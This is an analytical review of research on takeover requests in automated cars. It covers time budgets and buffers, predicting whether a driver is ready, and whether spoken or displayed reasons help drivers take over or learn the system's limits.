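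In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected the largest of these road datasets, with 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in ordinary use of Level 2 cars. Drivers often intervened without a request, so there was no takeover time to measure. Instead, the researchers examined what happened around the moment the system disengaged, in 6,206 takeovers where the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. When drivers braked or steered, they had started before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases, usually by a fraction of a second.

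In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Many drivers probably took over because the gap was shrinking, so these results don't show that they made things worse. Braking also takes time to work, and Wang and Zhou estimate that in about a quarter of the cases the danger had not passed after five seconds.

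### Leaving time for the manoeuvre

A driver who first touches the brake at 6.9 seconds is on time for a seven-second budget, but has a tenth of a second left in which to avoid the obstacle. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is the time left for the driver to steer or brake to avoid the hazard. In one experiment by Li and colleagues (2021), four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below the researchers' chosen limit. If the drivers in the log-normal example need this buffer, a seven-second budget leaves them three seconds to act, and about 32% will take longer. A ten-second budget leaves them six seconds, and 3.6% will take longer.

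Liang and colleagues also subtracted the takeover times from the time budgets recommended in ten experiments. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the remaining buffer 6 seconds, so car designers who try to make drivers react faster are working on less than a third of the budget.

How much time a driver needs depends on the hazard. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had 38 drivers take over in a simulator because of either a pedestrian in the road or a crashed vehicle. They measured the time from a driver's first input until the driver had dealt with the hazard. This time was longer and varied more with the pedestrian, who moved through the scene before stopping in the road. Whether the driver had been having a conversation or doing a memory task beforehand made less difference.

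### Time budgets that adapt

If drivers and situations differ this much, the car could set a separate time budget for each takeover. It would predict how long this driver will take in this situation, add a buffer, and issue the request that far in advance.

In a 2025 study, Liang and colleagues tried to find out how long the buffer should be. In a simulator, 57 drivers travelled at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway and had to change lanes to avoid a collision site. The car always issued the takeover request seven seconds before it would have reached the site. Each driver took control nine times, in three levels of traffic and with three versions of a memory task that involved pressing a button when a box returned to an earlier position. Nobody crashed, but in heavier traffic drivers braked harder, felt less safe and were less satisfied with how they had done.

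Drivers performed best and felt safest when they had a buffer of five to six seconds. Most wanted more than seven seconds in total. A rule based on these preferences adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. A driver with a predicted time of 2.7 seconds would get a budget of 9.05 seconds, or 251 metres at 100 km/h, and one with a predicted time of 5 seconds would get 10.3 seconds, or 286 metres. The average difference between the rule's budgets and those drivers said they wanted was 13% smaller than with a fixed seven seconds.

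This is weaker support for adaptive budgets than it seems. Every request in the experiment came seven seconds ahead, so a driver had a six-second buffer only if they reacted within one second. Quick drivers may have done better because they were more alert or more skilful, and a longer buffer might not help slow drivers as much. The comparison with a fixed seven-second budget also favours the adaptive rule, because most drivers wanted more than seven seconds. A fixed budget of nine might have matched their wishes about as well. The drivers never tried an adaptive budget. They also always had to make the same lane change, which may be why the buffer they wanted varied so little.

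The rule can also give a slower driver less time than a faster one. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. A practical version would need to smooth out this drop.

A car can give a long warning only if it has information about the problem in advance or can keep driving safely after detecting it. A time budget of 10.3 seconds at 100 km/h requires 286 metres of road, while Regulation No. 157 requires sensors to detect a target only 90 metres ahead at that speed. The car can announce a motorway exit early because the exit is on the map. To give an early warning of a broken-down lorry, it would need better sensors or a warning from other vehicles, both of which Zhang and colleagues recommend. It could also slow down to gain time. Travelling 194 metres takes seven seconds at 100 km/h and 8.7 seconds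 at 80 km/h.

### Predicting whether a driver is ready

To set an adaptive time budget, the car must predict the takeover time before it makes the request. It can base this prediction on the traffic, the time available, and the driver's past behaviour and current state. Liang and colleagues rate the evidence for steering and pedal sensors as strong, and the evidence for heart-rate monitors as still emerging. They describe gaze-tracking cameras as ready for use in one place and as emerging in another. These cameras have trouble in poor light or when something blocks the view of the face.

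Even an accurate reading of the driver's posture may not show how well they will drive. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover. Yet cars rely on similar signs to confirm that a driver is attentive. Earlier prediction systems had mixed results. DeepTake, a neural network, was 83% to 96% accurate at predicting whether, when and how well drivers would take over. Another system, which had to tell good control from bad and was restricted to a three-second window, scored only 64% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

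Sun and colleagues therefore simulate the driver's limitations. Their model driver misjudges distances, is alarmed by objects that approach quickly, and acts after a short delay. As the real driver steers and brakes, the software tries many combinations of these weaknesses and gives most weight to those that best reproduce the driver's recent movements. It then uses them to predict what the driver will do next. In tests with 41 people aged 20 to 35, this method identified hazardous takeovers earlier, and found more of them, than a version that did not adapt to the driver. But it works only once the driver has started driving, so it can't be used to decide how early the car should issue the request. It could help determine when the car should step in afterwards, for instance by adding braking force.

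### Whether a budget can be too long

Liang and colleagues argue that a longer time budget improves the takeover only up to a point, after which more time slowly makes it worse. Drivers who get a request long before they can see a problem may take it for a false alarm and ignore it, or carry on with what they were doing. In one experiment on two-stage warnings, drivers preferred an interval of seven seconds; with an interval of nine seconds, they paid more attention to their other task.

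The evidence for the downward half of this curve is thin, and the curve's shape is a sketch that isn't based on measurements. The warning about false alarms comes from Huang and Pitts, but the review lists only budgets of four and seven seconds for their experiment, and neither is long. Two other studies support longer budgets. Wu and colleagues tested 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and recommended 15, and older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15. Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable, partly because they wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe.

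If the time budget is too short, the driver may crash, whereas a single early request mostly wastes some of their time. Early requests become dangerous if drivers gradually learn to ignore them, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon is unlikely to detect this. On present evidence, a budget that is somewhat too long seems better than one that is somewhat too short.

### The time an explanation takes

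If the car gives a reason aloud, the driver's time budget runs down while they listen. In the experiment by Azimi and colleagues, a 15-word spoken sentence asked drivers to take control and continue until the car could resume. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, the sentence takes six seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers 167 metres. Six seconds is longer than a five-second budget and leaves only one second of a seven-second budget. The sentence also gave no reason, and adding "because fog has hidden the lane markings" would lengthen it to almost nine seconds.

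Drivers can act before a spoken sentence ends, so anything that comes late in it can't affect their first action. Half of the drivers in the log-normal example act within 2.4 seconds, when the voice has spoken about six words, and 96% act within six seconds. They would hear the rest while steering or braking, when they have the least attention to spare. A written message doesn't have this timing problem, but drivers have to read it when they should be looking at the road.

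The car can say "Take over. Lane markings lost" within two seconds. If it put the reason first, the driver would hear the reason sooner but the instruction about a second later. The car may not need to speak the instruction, because Regulation No. 157 already requires a picture of hands and a steering wheel, along with a sound or a vibration. A driver who recognises these signals knows what to do before the voice begins, so the car could use its first six words for the reason.

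## What a reason given with the request changes

If many drivers act after hearing only about six words, designers have to decide whether those words should include a reason. In most experiments that measured drivers' opinions, drivers liked being told the reason, but there is less evidence that hearing it improved their driving.

### What the message can contain

The simplest takeover request is an alarm that tells the driver to take over and nothing else. The message can also name the cause, the consequence for the car or the action the driver should take. In the fog example, the options might be:

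| Content | Message |
|---|---|
| Request only | "Take over" |
| Cause | "Take over. Fog ahead" |
| Consequence | "Take over. Lane markings lost" |
| Action | "Take over and slow down" |
| Cause and consequence | "Take over. Fog has hidden the lane markings" |

Researchers define "why" and "what" messages differently. Fu, Zou and Tan (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interpretable Information Types on Driver's Situational Awareness*, call the cause "why" and the consequence "what". Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, use "what" for the event ahead or the required action, and "why" for the reasoning behind it. "Fog ahead" could therefore be a "why" message in one experiment and a "what" message in the other, so a finding that "why" messages work better means little without the wording of the messages tested.

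Designers also have not agreed on how much detail to give. Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, reviewed 32 papers on in-car displays and found no common approach. About a third of the designs only announced the takeover, and another third added a reason. Only eight gave more detail, such as the distance left.

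### How soon drivers react

In *Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation*, Forster, Naujoks and colleagues (2017) tested whether speaking the reason aloud helps. Seventeen drivers each made two trips in a moving simulator, reading a magazine while the car drove itself at 130 km/h. On both trips, a second, conflicting set of lane markings appeared on the road. Twenty seconds earlier, two tones sounded and a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's view of the road, showed the cause. On one of the trips, a voice also said "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon." The voice gave drivers no new information, because the display already showed the cause.

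| Average time from the announcement | Tones only | Tones and speech |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 1.29 s | 1.42 s |
| A hand on the wheel | 7.84 s | 5.66 s |
| Magazine down, both hands free | 9.12 s | 6.13 s |
| Automation switched off | 9.86 s | 8.26 s |

Only the two differences in the middle rows were statistically significant. With so few drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement in the time to switch off.

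The benefit also came entirely from drivers who had the tones alone on their first trip. Those who heard the voice first took over about as quickly without it on their second. Forster and colleagues suggest that the voice had already taught them what the display meant. Practice may also explain the pattern, since drivers respond faster at their second takeover. This would have added to the benefit of speech in the first group and cancelled it in the other.

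Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of naming the cause more directly in *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors*. (The first author is not the Zhang who led the analysis of 129 studies.) Their 31 participants approached a crash at 40 to 55 km/h and had seven seconds to respond. Some messages began "An accident ahead", while others only pointed out that slowing down means fewer collisions. Drivers needed about 2.5 seconds to take over when the message did not name the accident, and 0.88 seconds less when it did.

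The standard error of this gain is 0.38 seconds, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.6 seconds. When the message didn't mention the accident, the experimenter also pressed the brake to imitate a car slowing itself, which may have made drivers feel less need to act. The participants also had no other task, so they had less to catch up on than someone watching a film.

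Other additions to the request made drivers slower. *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance* (Kim, van Egmond and Happee, 2021) reviewed 25 simulator studies. In one, by van den Beukel and colleagues, drivers took 4.32 seconds to act after a sound alone and 4.88 seconds when a picture of hands holding a wheel came with it. In another, by Roche and colleagues, adding a visual signal raised the time from 3.24 to 4.61 seconds. Neither addition included a reason for the request, so these results are mainly evidence that giving drivers something else to look at slows them down.

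An experiment by Walch and colleagues is closer to the fog example. According to Colley and colleagues, a head-up display showed a fog warning before the instruction to take over. Drivers took longer to take over with the warning but felt more comfortable. Kim and colleagues point out that a slower takeover can be safer if the driver has used the time to understand the situation.

### What drivers do next

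Fu, Zou and Tan studied whether drivers responded correctly after taking over. Twenty people drove in a simulated city at 50 km/h until a sensor failed 100 to 150 metres before a junction, which left them roughly 7 to 11 seconds. A takeover counted as successful if the driver then followed the route on the navigation display, which could lead left, right or straight on. Each person made four takeovers, one with each type of message. They also rated their own situation awareness on a scale that adds their understanding to the attention they had to spare and subtracts the attention the situation demanded.

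| Message on the central screen | Followed the route | Self-rated awareness, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20% | – |
| Cause | 35% | +3.75 |
| Consequence | 70% | +5.05 |
| Cause and consequence | 90% | +5.65 |

Stating the consequence of a failure helped twice as many drivers follow the route as stating its cause. Fu and colleagues argue that a driver who knows only which part has failed must still work out what the car can no longer do. By this reasoning, "Lane markings lost" is more useful than "Front camera obscured".

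These success rates are hard to interpret. A driver who picked one of three directions at random would be right about a third of the time, yet only a fifth of drivers succeeded without an explanation. The route also appeared on the same screen as the message, so a fuller message may have helped simply by keeping drivers looking at the screen long enough to see which way to turn. Looking at the screen for longer could be dangerous on a real road.

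Pictures can show the cause of the request or the action to take without drawing the driver's eyes off the road. With augmented reality, the car overlays them on the driver's view through the windscreen. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2014) with 46 drivers, in which some saw a red area marking the danger and others saw a green path to follow. A quarter of the drivers shown the red area braked to a stop without changing lanes, while nobody shown the green path did. None of the drivers shown the red area checked the neighbouring lane when they changed lanes. The drivers shown the green path all took similar paths around the obstacle.

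Eriksson and colleagues found a similar difference when a slow vehicle blocked the lane. An arrow or a coloured carpet on the road helped drivers finish the manoeuvre sooner, but marking the vehicle with a sphere did not. None of these pictures significantly changed how soon drivers first reacted.

Guidance of this kind works only if the car can still determine the right action. The simulator's software always had the location of the free lane, but a car that requests a takeover because it can't detect the lane markings may draw its green path in the wrong place.

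### What drivers notice

To test how much people took in, Colley and colleagues showed 225 people online a one-minute video of an automated car approaching roadworks on a two-lane highway. Eleven seconds before the end, eight of the nine groups saw a takeover request, and the ninth saw none. The simplest requests gave only the need to take over and the time left. The next level added the reason, "Roadwork ahead", and more detailed ones added facts such as the distance and the speed limit. The most detailed version also highlighted objects on the road. Four of the eight groups also heard a spoken message.

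Afterwards, everyone answered four questions about the drive, such as the colour of the vehicle in front and the number of people at the roadworks. The groups that saw the simplest requests averaged 1.16 correct answers without speech and 1.12 with it. Adding the reason hardly changed the averages, which were 1.16 and 1.20. The groups given the most detailed requests averaged 1.72 and 1.84, but people who received no request also averaged 1.72.

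Detail helped partly because it gave people the answers. Only 8% of those who saw the reason without speech knew the speed limit, compared with 64% in two of the groups told it. Colley and colleagues conclude that telling drivers they need to take over is enough. They also report that adding speech reduced what people noticed, but the averages were almost the same, at 1.39 with speech and 1.44 without.

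The study is weak evidence against giving reasons, because nobody had to drive. A driver also has little use for the colour of the car ahead, and could forget it while still understanding that a lane is about to close. The experiment does show that people can feel better informed without noticing more. Those who saw the most detailed display without speech rated their own awareness much higher than those who had no request did, but both groups answered the same number of questions correctly. The awareness ratings that Fu, Zou and Tan collected may have the same weakness.

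### Where drivers look

If a reason helps drivers look in the right place, it should affect their eye movements, but few of these experiments recorded them. In the magazine experiment, speech made no difference to drivers' first look at the road, probably because the tones had already caught their attention. The researchers did not report whether drivers then looked at the conflicting lane markings any sooner.

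Information on a screen can draw drivers' eyes away from the road. In 2022 Gonçalves and colleagues found that when the instrument panel showed supporting information, drivers looked at it longer, and at the road less, just before they decided what to do. A head-up display reduces this competition between screen and road. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) compared head-up displays with displays lower in the car in two simulator studies. It suggests using head-up displays and giving drivers more time to respond for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and using lower displays with less time for hazards in simple surroundings.

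### Understanding, trust and liking

Drivers may understand a reason better when they have time to read it. *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving to Support Driver Understanding* (Dixon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) examines cars that block the driver's input or take control away, for instance in immediate danger. After such an intervention, the 46 participants saw text messages that gave the reason for it or described how control was now divided between them and the car. Giving the reason improved participants' understanding and trust, and made them rely on the automation more appropriately.

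The driving situation affected drivers' opinion of the car's behaviour far more than the message did. Drivers also looked at the car's displays more often when the car took control away than when it blocked them. Control stayed with the car or passed to it in these cases, so the results support giving reasons in general but do not show that drivers can use a reason while taking over.

Experiments with takeovers have found less effect on trust. In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (2021), Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues had 23 people play a game on a tablet until a beep signalled them to take over. On some trips, a spoken explanation followed the beep. The explanation made no significant difference to their trust in the car, perhaps because each person heard it only once. Taylor, Wang and Jeon also found no difference in rated trust between an in-car robot that explained everything at once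 and one that gave further details only when asked.

It is easier to show that people liked the added speech. Sixteen of the 17 magazine readers preferred the version with speech, and they rated its usability at 92 out of 100, compared with 74 for tones alone. The one who disagreed said speech could become annoying if it came too often, which an experiment with two short trips can't test.

In the experiment with the robots, nine of the 30 participants never asked for more explanation, and only three asked in more than four events. Eighteen preferred the robot that explained everything at once. Participants thought having to ask could be dangerous when time was short, and they rated takeovers as more effort with the robot that waited to be asked. But some told Taylor and colleagues that the full explanation was distracting or unnecessary.

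### Speech, text, pictures or vibration

Drivers who are looking elsewhere respond slowly to a purely visual request. In an experiment by Politis and colleagues, tabulated by Kim and colleagues, drivers playing a game on a tablet took 6.91 seconds to respond to a visual request, 2.24 seconds to a sound and 2.85 seconds to a vibration. Regulation No. 157 already rules out purely visual requests, so the practical question is which channel to use for the reason once an alarm has got the driver's attention.

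*Investigating effects of multimodal explanations using multiple In-vehicle displays for takeover request* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compared three channels: speech in place of a plain alert, text on a coloured background added to the instrument cluster, and changes in the colour of the light inside the car. In a simulator, 82 participants took over in several urgent situations. Speech generally produced the best takeover performance, measured by time and errors, followed by the instrument cluster. The light had little or no effect.

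Explanations given through two channels worked better than those given through one or all three. A simple rule against visual information would be too strong, because text on the instrument cluster did help. The extra picture in van den Beukel and colleagues' experiment showed drivers what to do with their hands, which they probably knew already. Text may be worth the time it takes to read if it tells drivers something they don't know.

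Vibration can hardly express a reason such as "fog", but it can indicate a direction. According to Kim and colleagues, drivers steered sooner, and more often towards the correct lane, when the seat vibrated on one side. Designers can also send the request to the phone or tablet the driver is using. When Melcher and colleagues tried this with 44 drivers, the average time fell from 3.78 to 3.44 seconds, but the difference could have been due to chance.

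Newer prototypes combine several of these channels. In *Crying Jaywalker! Notifying Take-Over-Requests and Critical Events in Operational Driving Domain*, Pratticò, Valente and Lamberti (2025) paired drawings on the windscreen with spoken explanations and abstract sounds. If Lee and colleagues are right about the limit of two channels, designers should have evidence that each added channel helps.

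### How much to tell the driver

The main argument for saying little is that the driver has no time to listen. One spoken explanation in the tablet-game experiment described an erratic red car, its recent lane changes and the possibility that its driver was ill or drunk, and ended with an instruction to take over. In English it is 35 words long, which takes 14 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. The participants heard it in German, but they had only 15 seconds between the beep and the hazard. One of them told Wiehr and colleagues that the beep had made the task clear, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me." Most participants still ranked a beep with no explanation last.

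Colley and colleagues add the practical objection that a car able to describe everything relevant about the scene could perhaps also drive through it without asking for help. The details it does provide may be wrong, for example if it has misread a speed limit. This objection is strongest against long descriptions. A car that has lost the lane markings can report that even if it has little other information about the road.

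Naming the cause of a request can help because the driver may not be able to work it out by looking at the road. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, point out that in complex traffic a driver may see several possible triggers at once and hesitate. Someone who looks up to find fog, low sun and a lorry drifting towards the lane has to decide which of them needs a response, unless the request gives a reason such as "lane markings lost". When a sensor has failed, the driver may see nothing outside the car that explains the request.

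This suggests that a reason is most useful when the driver can't see the cause or sees too many possible causes. The experiments loosely fit this idea. Naming the cause added almost nothing when roadworks were plainly visible in the video, whereas explanations seemed to help a lot after an invisible sensor failure. But the two experiments measured different things, and the drivers who reacted sooner to "An accident ahead" were already watching an almost empty road. None of these experiments varied only how visible the cause was.

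On this evidence, designers have good reason to follow the alarm with a few spoken words that name the cause or its consequence, but not with a long description. Lee and colleagues found that speech helped even in urgent situations, so a short time budget does not rule it out. Whether to name the cause or the consequence is less certain, because the evidence comes largely from one experiment with 20 people and a doubtful measure of success.

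All 25 studies in the review by Kim and colleagues took place in simulators, and many participants in the later studies were young. Those who heard about the accident were 21 to 26, and those who played the tablet game were 21 to 29. These drivers also received their requests within about an hour. Someone who has driven the same car for a year may recognise the alarm instantly and no longer listen to the words after it.

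### When the reason is wrong

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers designed the road to match the message, so the stated reason was always true. Taylor and colleagues, however, made one in three pieces of the robot's information false for half of their participants. These drivers took an average of 2.45 seconds to take over after the robot finished saying "please take over", compared with 1.54 seconds for those who heard only accurate information. The researchers suggest that drivers checked the road for confirmation and had to think again when they did not find it.

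Drivers who heard false information also complied with fewer requests than those who heard accurate information when the robot waited to be asked, but the two groups complied about equally when it explained everything at once. Taylor, Wang and Jeon think this suggests that full explanations can lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Drivers who had heard false information also reached a higher top speed after the full explanation, about 90 km/h compared with 85. But participants refused only nine of 240 requests, and everyone met the robot with the full explanation first, so the differences could partly reflect experience.

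The drivers could check these false statements against the road, and they rated the inaccurate robot as less accurate. A driver could not catch an unfaithful reason this way, such as "Fog ahead" when there is fog but something else triggered the request. The driver would probably take over as quickly as if fog had triggered it, so takeover times would not reveal the mistake either.

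## Reasons given before the request or after the handover

Drivers can take in only a few words in the seconds around a takeover request. They have more time to listen before the request, or once they have taken over and the situation is calm. A reason given afterwards can't help with that takeover, but it can teach drivers the system's limits. They may then be less surprised by the next request, or notice when the car should have made one and didn't.

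### Explaining a takeover afterwards

Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) tested whether explanations make drivers trust an automated car more. Forty people each took over three times in a simulator, and the cause was more obvious in some situations than in others. Half of them received an explanation, which Matsuo and colleagues say came 14 seconds after the request.

The explanations did not raise trust or acceptance. Drivers who received no explanation trusted the car as much after each takeover as before it, while those who received one trusted it less after a takeover caused by roadworks. This drop may be appropriate, since a driver who has just learned that the car can't handle roadworks has good reason to trust it less there. By contrast, Kraus and colleagues (2019) found in *The more you know* that takeovers and malfunctions temporarily lowered trust unless drivers had been told about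 the system's limits before the drive. Drivers may accept a limit more easily when the car's maker admits it in advance.

The explanations did make drivers feel more strongly that they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. Matsuo and colleagues point out that the experiment did not check whether this understanding was correct. Almost any cause that fits the scene could produce the same feeling, so a questionnaire about felt understanding mainly measures whether an explanation is plausible. To find out what drivers have learned, researchers must ask questions with right and wrong answers, or watch what drivers do when the system reaches a limit.

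Understanding a system correctly also seems to matter more for safety than trusting it. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied a system that keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. When it failed, drivers' reactions depended on their mental model (their idea of how the system works and what it can't do), but their trust in the system had no effect.

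### Testing what drivers have learned

Matsuo and colleagues tested drivers' understanding in both ways. The car in their simulator drove at 80 km/h and could not handle curves with a radius below 230 metres or visibility below 40 metres. It requested a takeover ten seconds before it reached either limit.

The 45 participants, aged 22 to 28, were split into three equal groups. One group heard only "Take over!", and another also heard the cause, such as "Thick fog". The third group heard the cause and, later, an explanation of the system's limit. This explanation began five seconds after the driver switched the system back on, typically about 40 seconds after the takeover, and lasted ten seconds. For fog, drivers heard that the car has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when visibility is 40 metres or less. They heard a similar explanation for curves.

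The researchers made the cause of a takeover request hard to guess by including both fog and a curve in each of the first nine drives. At most one of the two exceeded a limit in any drive. In three drives, the car requested a takeover because of a sharp curve, and the fog was thin. In three others, it did so because of thick fog, and the curve was harmless. In the last three, the car handled both without help. Four simpler drives followed, with only fog or only a curve.

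On the 14th drive, the car approached a sharp curve in clear weather and failed to request a takeover. It switched itself off when it passed its limit, and would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later unless the driver acted. Afterwards, the participants took a written test in which they read descriptions of the first 13 drives, including the visibility and the radius of any curve, and answered whether the car could drive itself in each.

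| | No cause | Cause named | Cause named and limit explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score on the written test | 9 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Took over before the system switched off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Collided | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The differences in test scores between the groups were all statistically significant. The score of 9 is only one point above what someone would have scored by answering "no" to every question. Yet before driving, everyone had read a manual that gave the exact figures for both limits, along with other limits that never came up. They took the test at most two hours after reading the manual, so reading about a limit once was a poor way to learn it.

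Naming the cause improved drivers' scores but hardly changed what they did when the warning failed. Drivers who also heard an explanation of the limit took over significantly earlier than those who heard no cause. They also tended to act earlier than those who heard only the cause, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.070; the usual threshold is 0.05).

The counts are similarly uncertain. Collisions differed significantly when Matsuo and colleagues compared all three groups at once (p = 0.044). An exact test comparing only the two groups that heard the cause gives a p-value of about 0.08 for collisions and about 0.025 for the number of drivers who took over before the system switched off. Explaining the limit probably helped drivers more than naming the cause alone, but a larger experiment would have to confirm this.

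It is also unclear which part of the explanation helped. The explanation repeated the cause, gave a figure for the limit and described the car's difficulty, all at a time when the driver could listen. The figure alone might account for the high test scores, since the test gave the visibility and the radius of each curve. It might also have helped on the road, where signs showed the radius of the curve ahead.

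Drivers with higher test scores tended to take over earlier in the failure, but the correlation was modest (0.35). Some drivers evidently knew the limit but didn't act on it in time. Schwindt-Drews (2024) similarly warns in *From Concept to Action* that a driver's general mental model may not match the one they apply while driving. The failure itself may also have taught some participants about sharp curves before they took the test.

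The conditions favoured learning. There were only two limits, and each caused four requests within a single session. All the participants were young, and none had another task, so they could watch the curve approach. Someone watching a film would not see the curve, however well they knew the limit. The failure tested only the limit on curves, so there is no evidence that drivers would have acted on what they had learned about fog. The longer explanation did not increase the effort drivers reported, which is encouraging, but drivers may tolerate eight explanations more easily than years of them.

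### What drivers learn without explanations

Most drivers learn about their car from the manual, perhaps a video, and their own experience. Matsuo and colleagues cite a study by Boelhouwer and colleagues in which manuals did not seem to help people decide correctly when to take over. They also cite Zhou and colleagues, who found that instruction beforehand made drivers faster and more successful at their first takeover, and Ebnali and colleagues, who found benefits from training by video or in a simulator. But after a few takeovers, drivers had forgotten much of what they had learned.

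Experience can make up for some missing information. In *The impact of a priori information on drivers mental models*, 45 people drove for half an hour in a simulator. Some had learned beforehand about all the system limits they would meet, and others about only a third of them. After the drive, the less informed group understood the system about as well as the fully informed group had before it, but until then they had relied on a system they understood less well.

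Many of a system's limits don't come up on a real road. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025), in *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers’ First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems*, studied 29 people using Mercedes' Drive Pilot for the first time on a German motorway. A short video made their knowledge of the system more accurate and more complete, and improved their understanding of some limits it did not cover. After the drive, their knowledge was more accurate still but less complete. They had forgotten some limits, particularly those they had not encountered.

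Explanations given after a takeover can't prevent this kind of forgetting, because they cover only limits the driver has just met. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth therefore recommend in-car systems that remind drivers of rare but dangerous limits. Before an evening drive west, for example, a car might remind the driver about low sun.

A better display may not be enough to correct drivers' misunderstandings. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) observed people using several driving-automation systems and found that they made errors with every interface, such as mistaking which mode the car was in. Much of the misuse came from drivers' existing beliefs about the system. An explanation after a takeover at least gives drivers an event to compare with those beliefs.

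### Telling drivers in advance

The car can also prepare drivers before it asks them to take over. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes software that would predict the need for a handover and work out the reason in the same process.

A planning program would simulate where the car's current decisions lead, using a simplified model of the road and the car's possible actions. A second program would check the predicted situations against descriptions of danger written in a description logic, a language for stating facts and rules that a computer can reason with. If this program found a danger, the planner would look for another course of action, which might make the handover unnecessary. If the planner found none, the car would warn the driver early.

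As an illustration, engineers might define a situation as critical if, at some time t in the next 30 seconds,

LaneClosed(t) ∧ ErraticCarNear(t)

where ∧ means "and". When the program finds a time at which both conditions hold, it has also found the reason: a lane closes while an erratic driver is nearby. A language program would then turn the result into a short sentence. Because the reason comes from the calculation that triggered the handover, it should be faithful, provided the language program does not distort it. It could still be wrong about the road. If the sensors had mistaken a careful driver for an erratic one, the message would accurately report the car's mistake.

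Wiehr and colleagues wrote the messages in their tablet-game experiment themselves, so it tested how people respond to such messages but did not test the software. Each of the 23 participants experienced four kinds of handover. In two of these, a voice prepared them 30 seconds before the hazard and 15 seconds before the beep, with either a general notice to watch the road or one that included the explanation. In the other two, they heard either the beep alone or the beep followed by the explanation.

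| Type of handover | Average rank (1 = best) | Time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice with explanation | 1.70 | 5.35 |
| Early notice only | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |

Participants clearly preferred early notice, but adding the explanation made no significant difference to their ranking. They felt least time pressure after the general notice, and about the same pressure whether the explanation came before or after the beep. Eight participants complained that the early explanation took too long or contained too much information. This suggests that the warning time mattered more than the reason, though a shorter explanation might have worked better.

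The study is small because the pandemic stopped it before it reached the planned 48 participants. Wiehr and colleagues do not report whether early notice made people drive better, but they cite earlier work in which a sound before the handover led drivers to look at the road more and put their other task aside sooner.

Early notice is possible only if the car can predict the problem. At 100 km/h, a car travels 833 metres in 30 seconds, which is far beyond the detection range that Regulation No. 157 requires. The car could have data on a registered construction site that far ahead, and other vehicles could report an erratic driver, but Wiehr and colleagues consider it unrealistic to predict 30 seconds ahead that someone nearby will run a red light.

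### When the car gives no warning

The car also can't give early notice of a danger it doesn't recognise. In this case, called a silent failure, it keeps driving without requesting a takeover, so it has no chance to give a reason. One remedy is to show the driver continuously what the car has detected and plans to do, so that they can spot the mistake.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested such displays for Level 2 cars, whose drivers must watch the road. Forty-eight people sat in a simulator while the car drove through a city by day or night. One group had no extra display. For the others, a head-up display showed boxes around detected objects, a green line along the car's planned path, or both. Each person faced six silent failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board. During these failures, the display left out the box around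 the hazard or drew the planned path straight through it.

Drivers who saw the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than those with no extra display (ratings ranged from 2.3 to 7). They also rated it higher than those who saw both the boxes and the path, perhaps because the combined display was too cluttered. Showing the path mainly increased trust. Compared with no extra display, trust was about 16 points higher with the path alone and about 21 points higher with both (ratings ranged from 0 to 91).

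Drivers took over in time in about 85% of the failures, and the displays had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by improving awareness. Their statistical model supports this because drivers with a display reported more awareness, and those who reported more awareness were more likely to take over successfully.

But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended. Someone who had just avoided a pedestrian might well remember being more alert than someone who had failed to react. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings. They also report lower awareness at night in the results but higher awareness at night in the discussion. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the displays prevent crashes.

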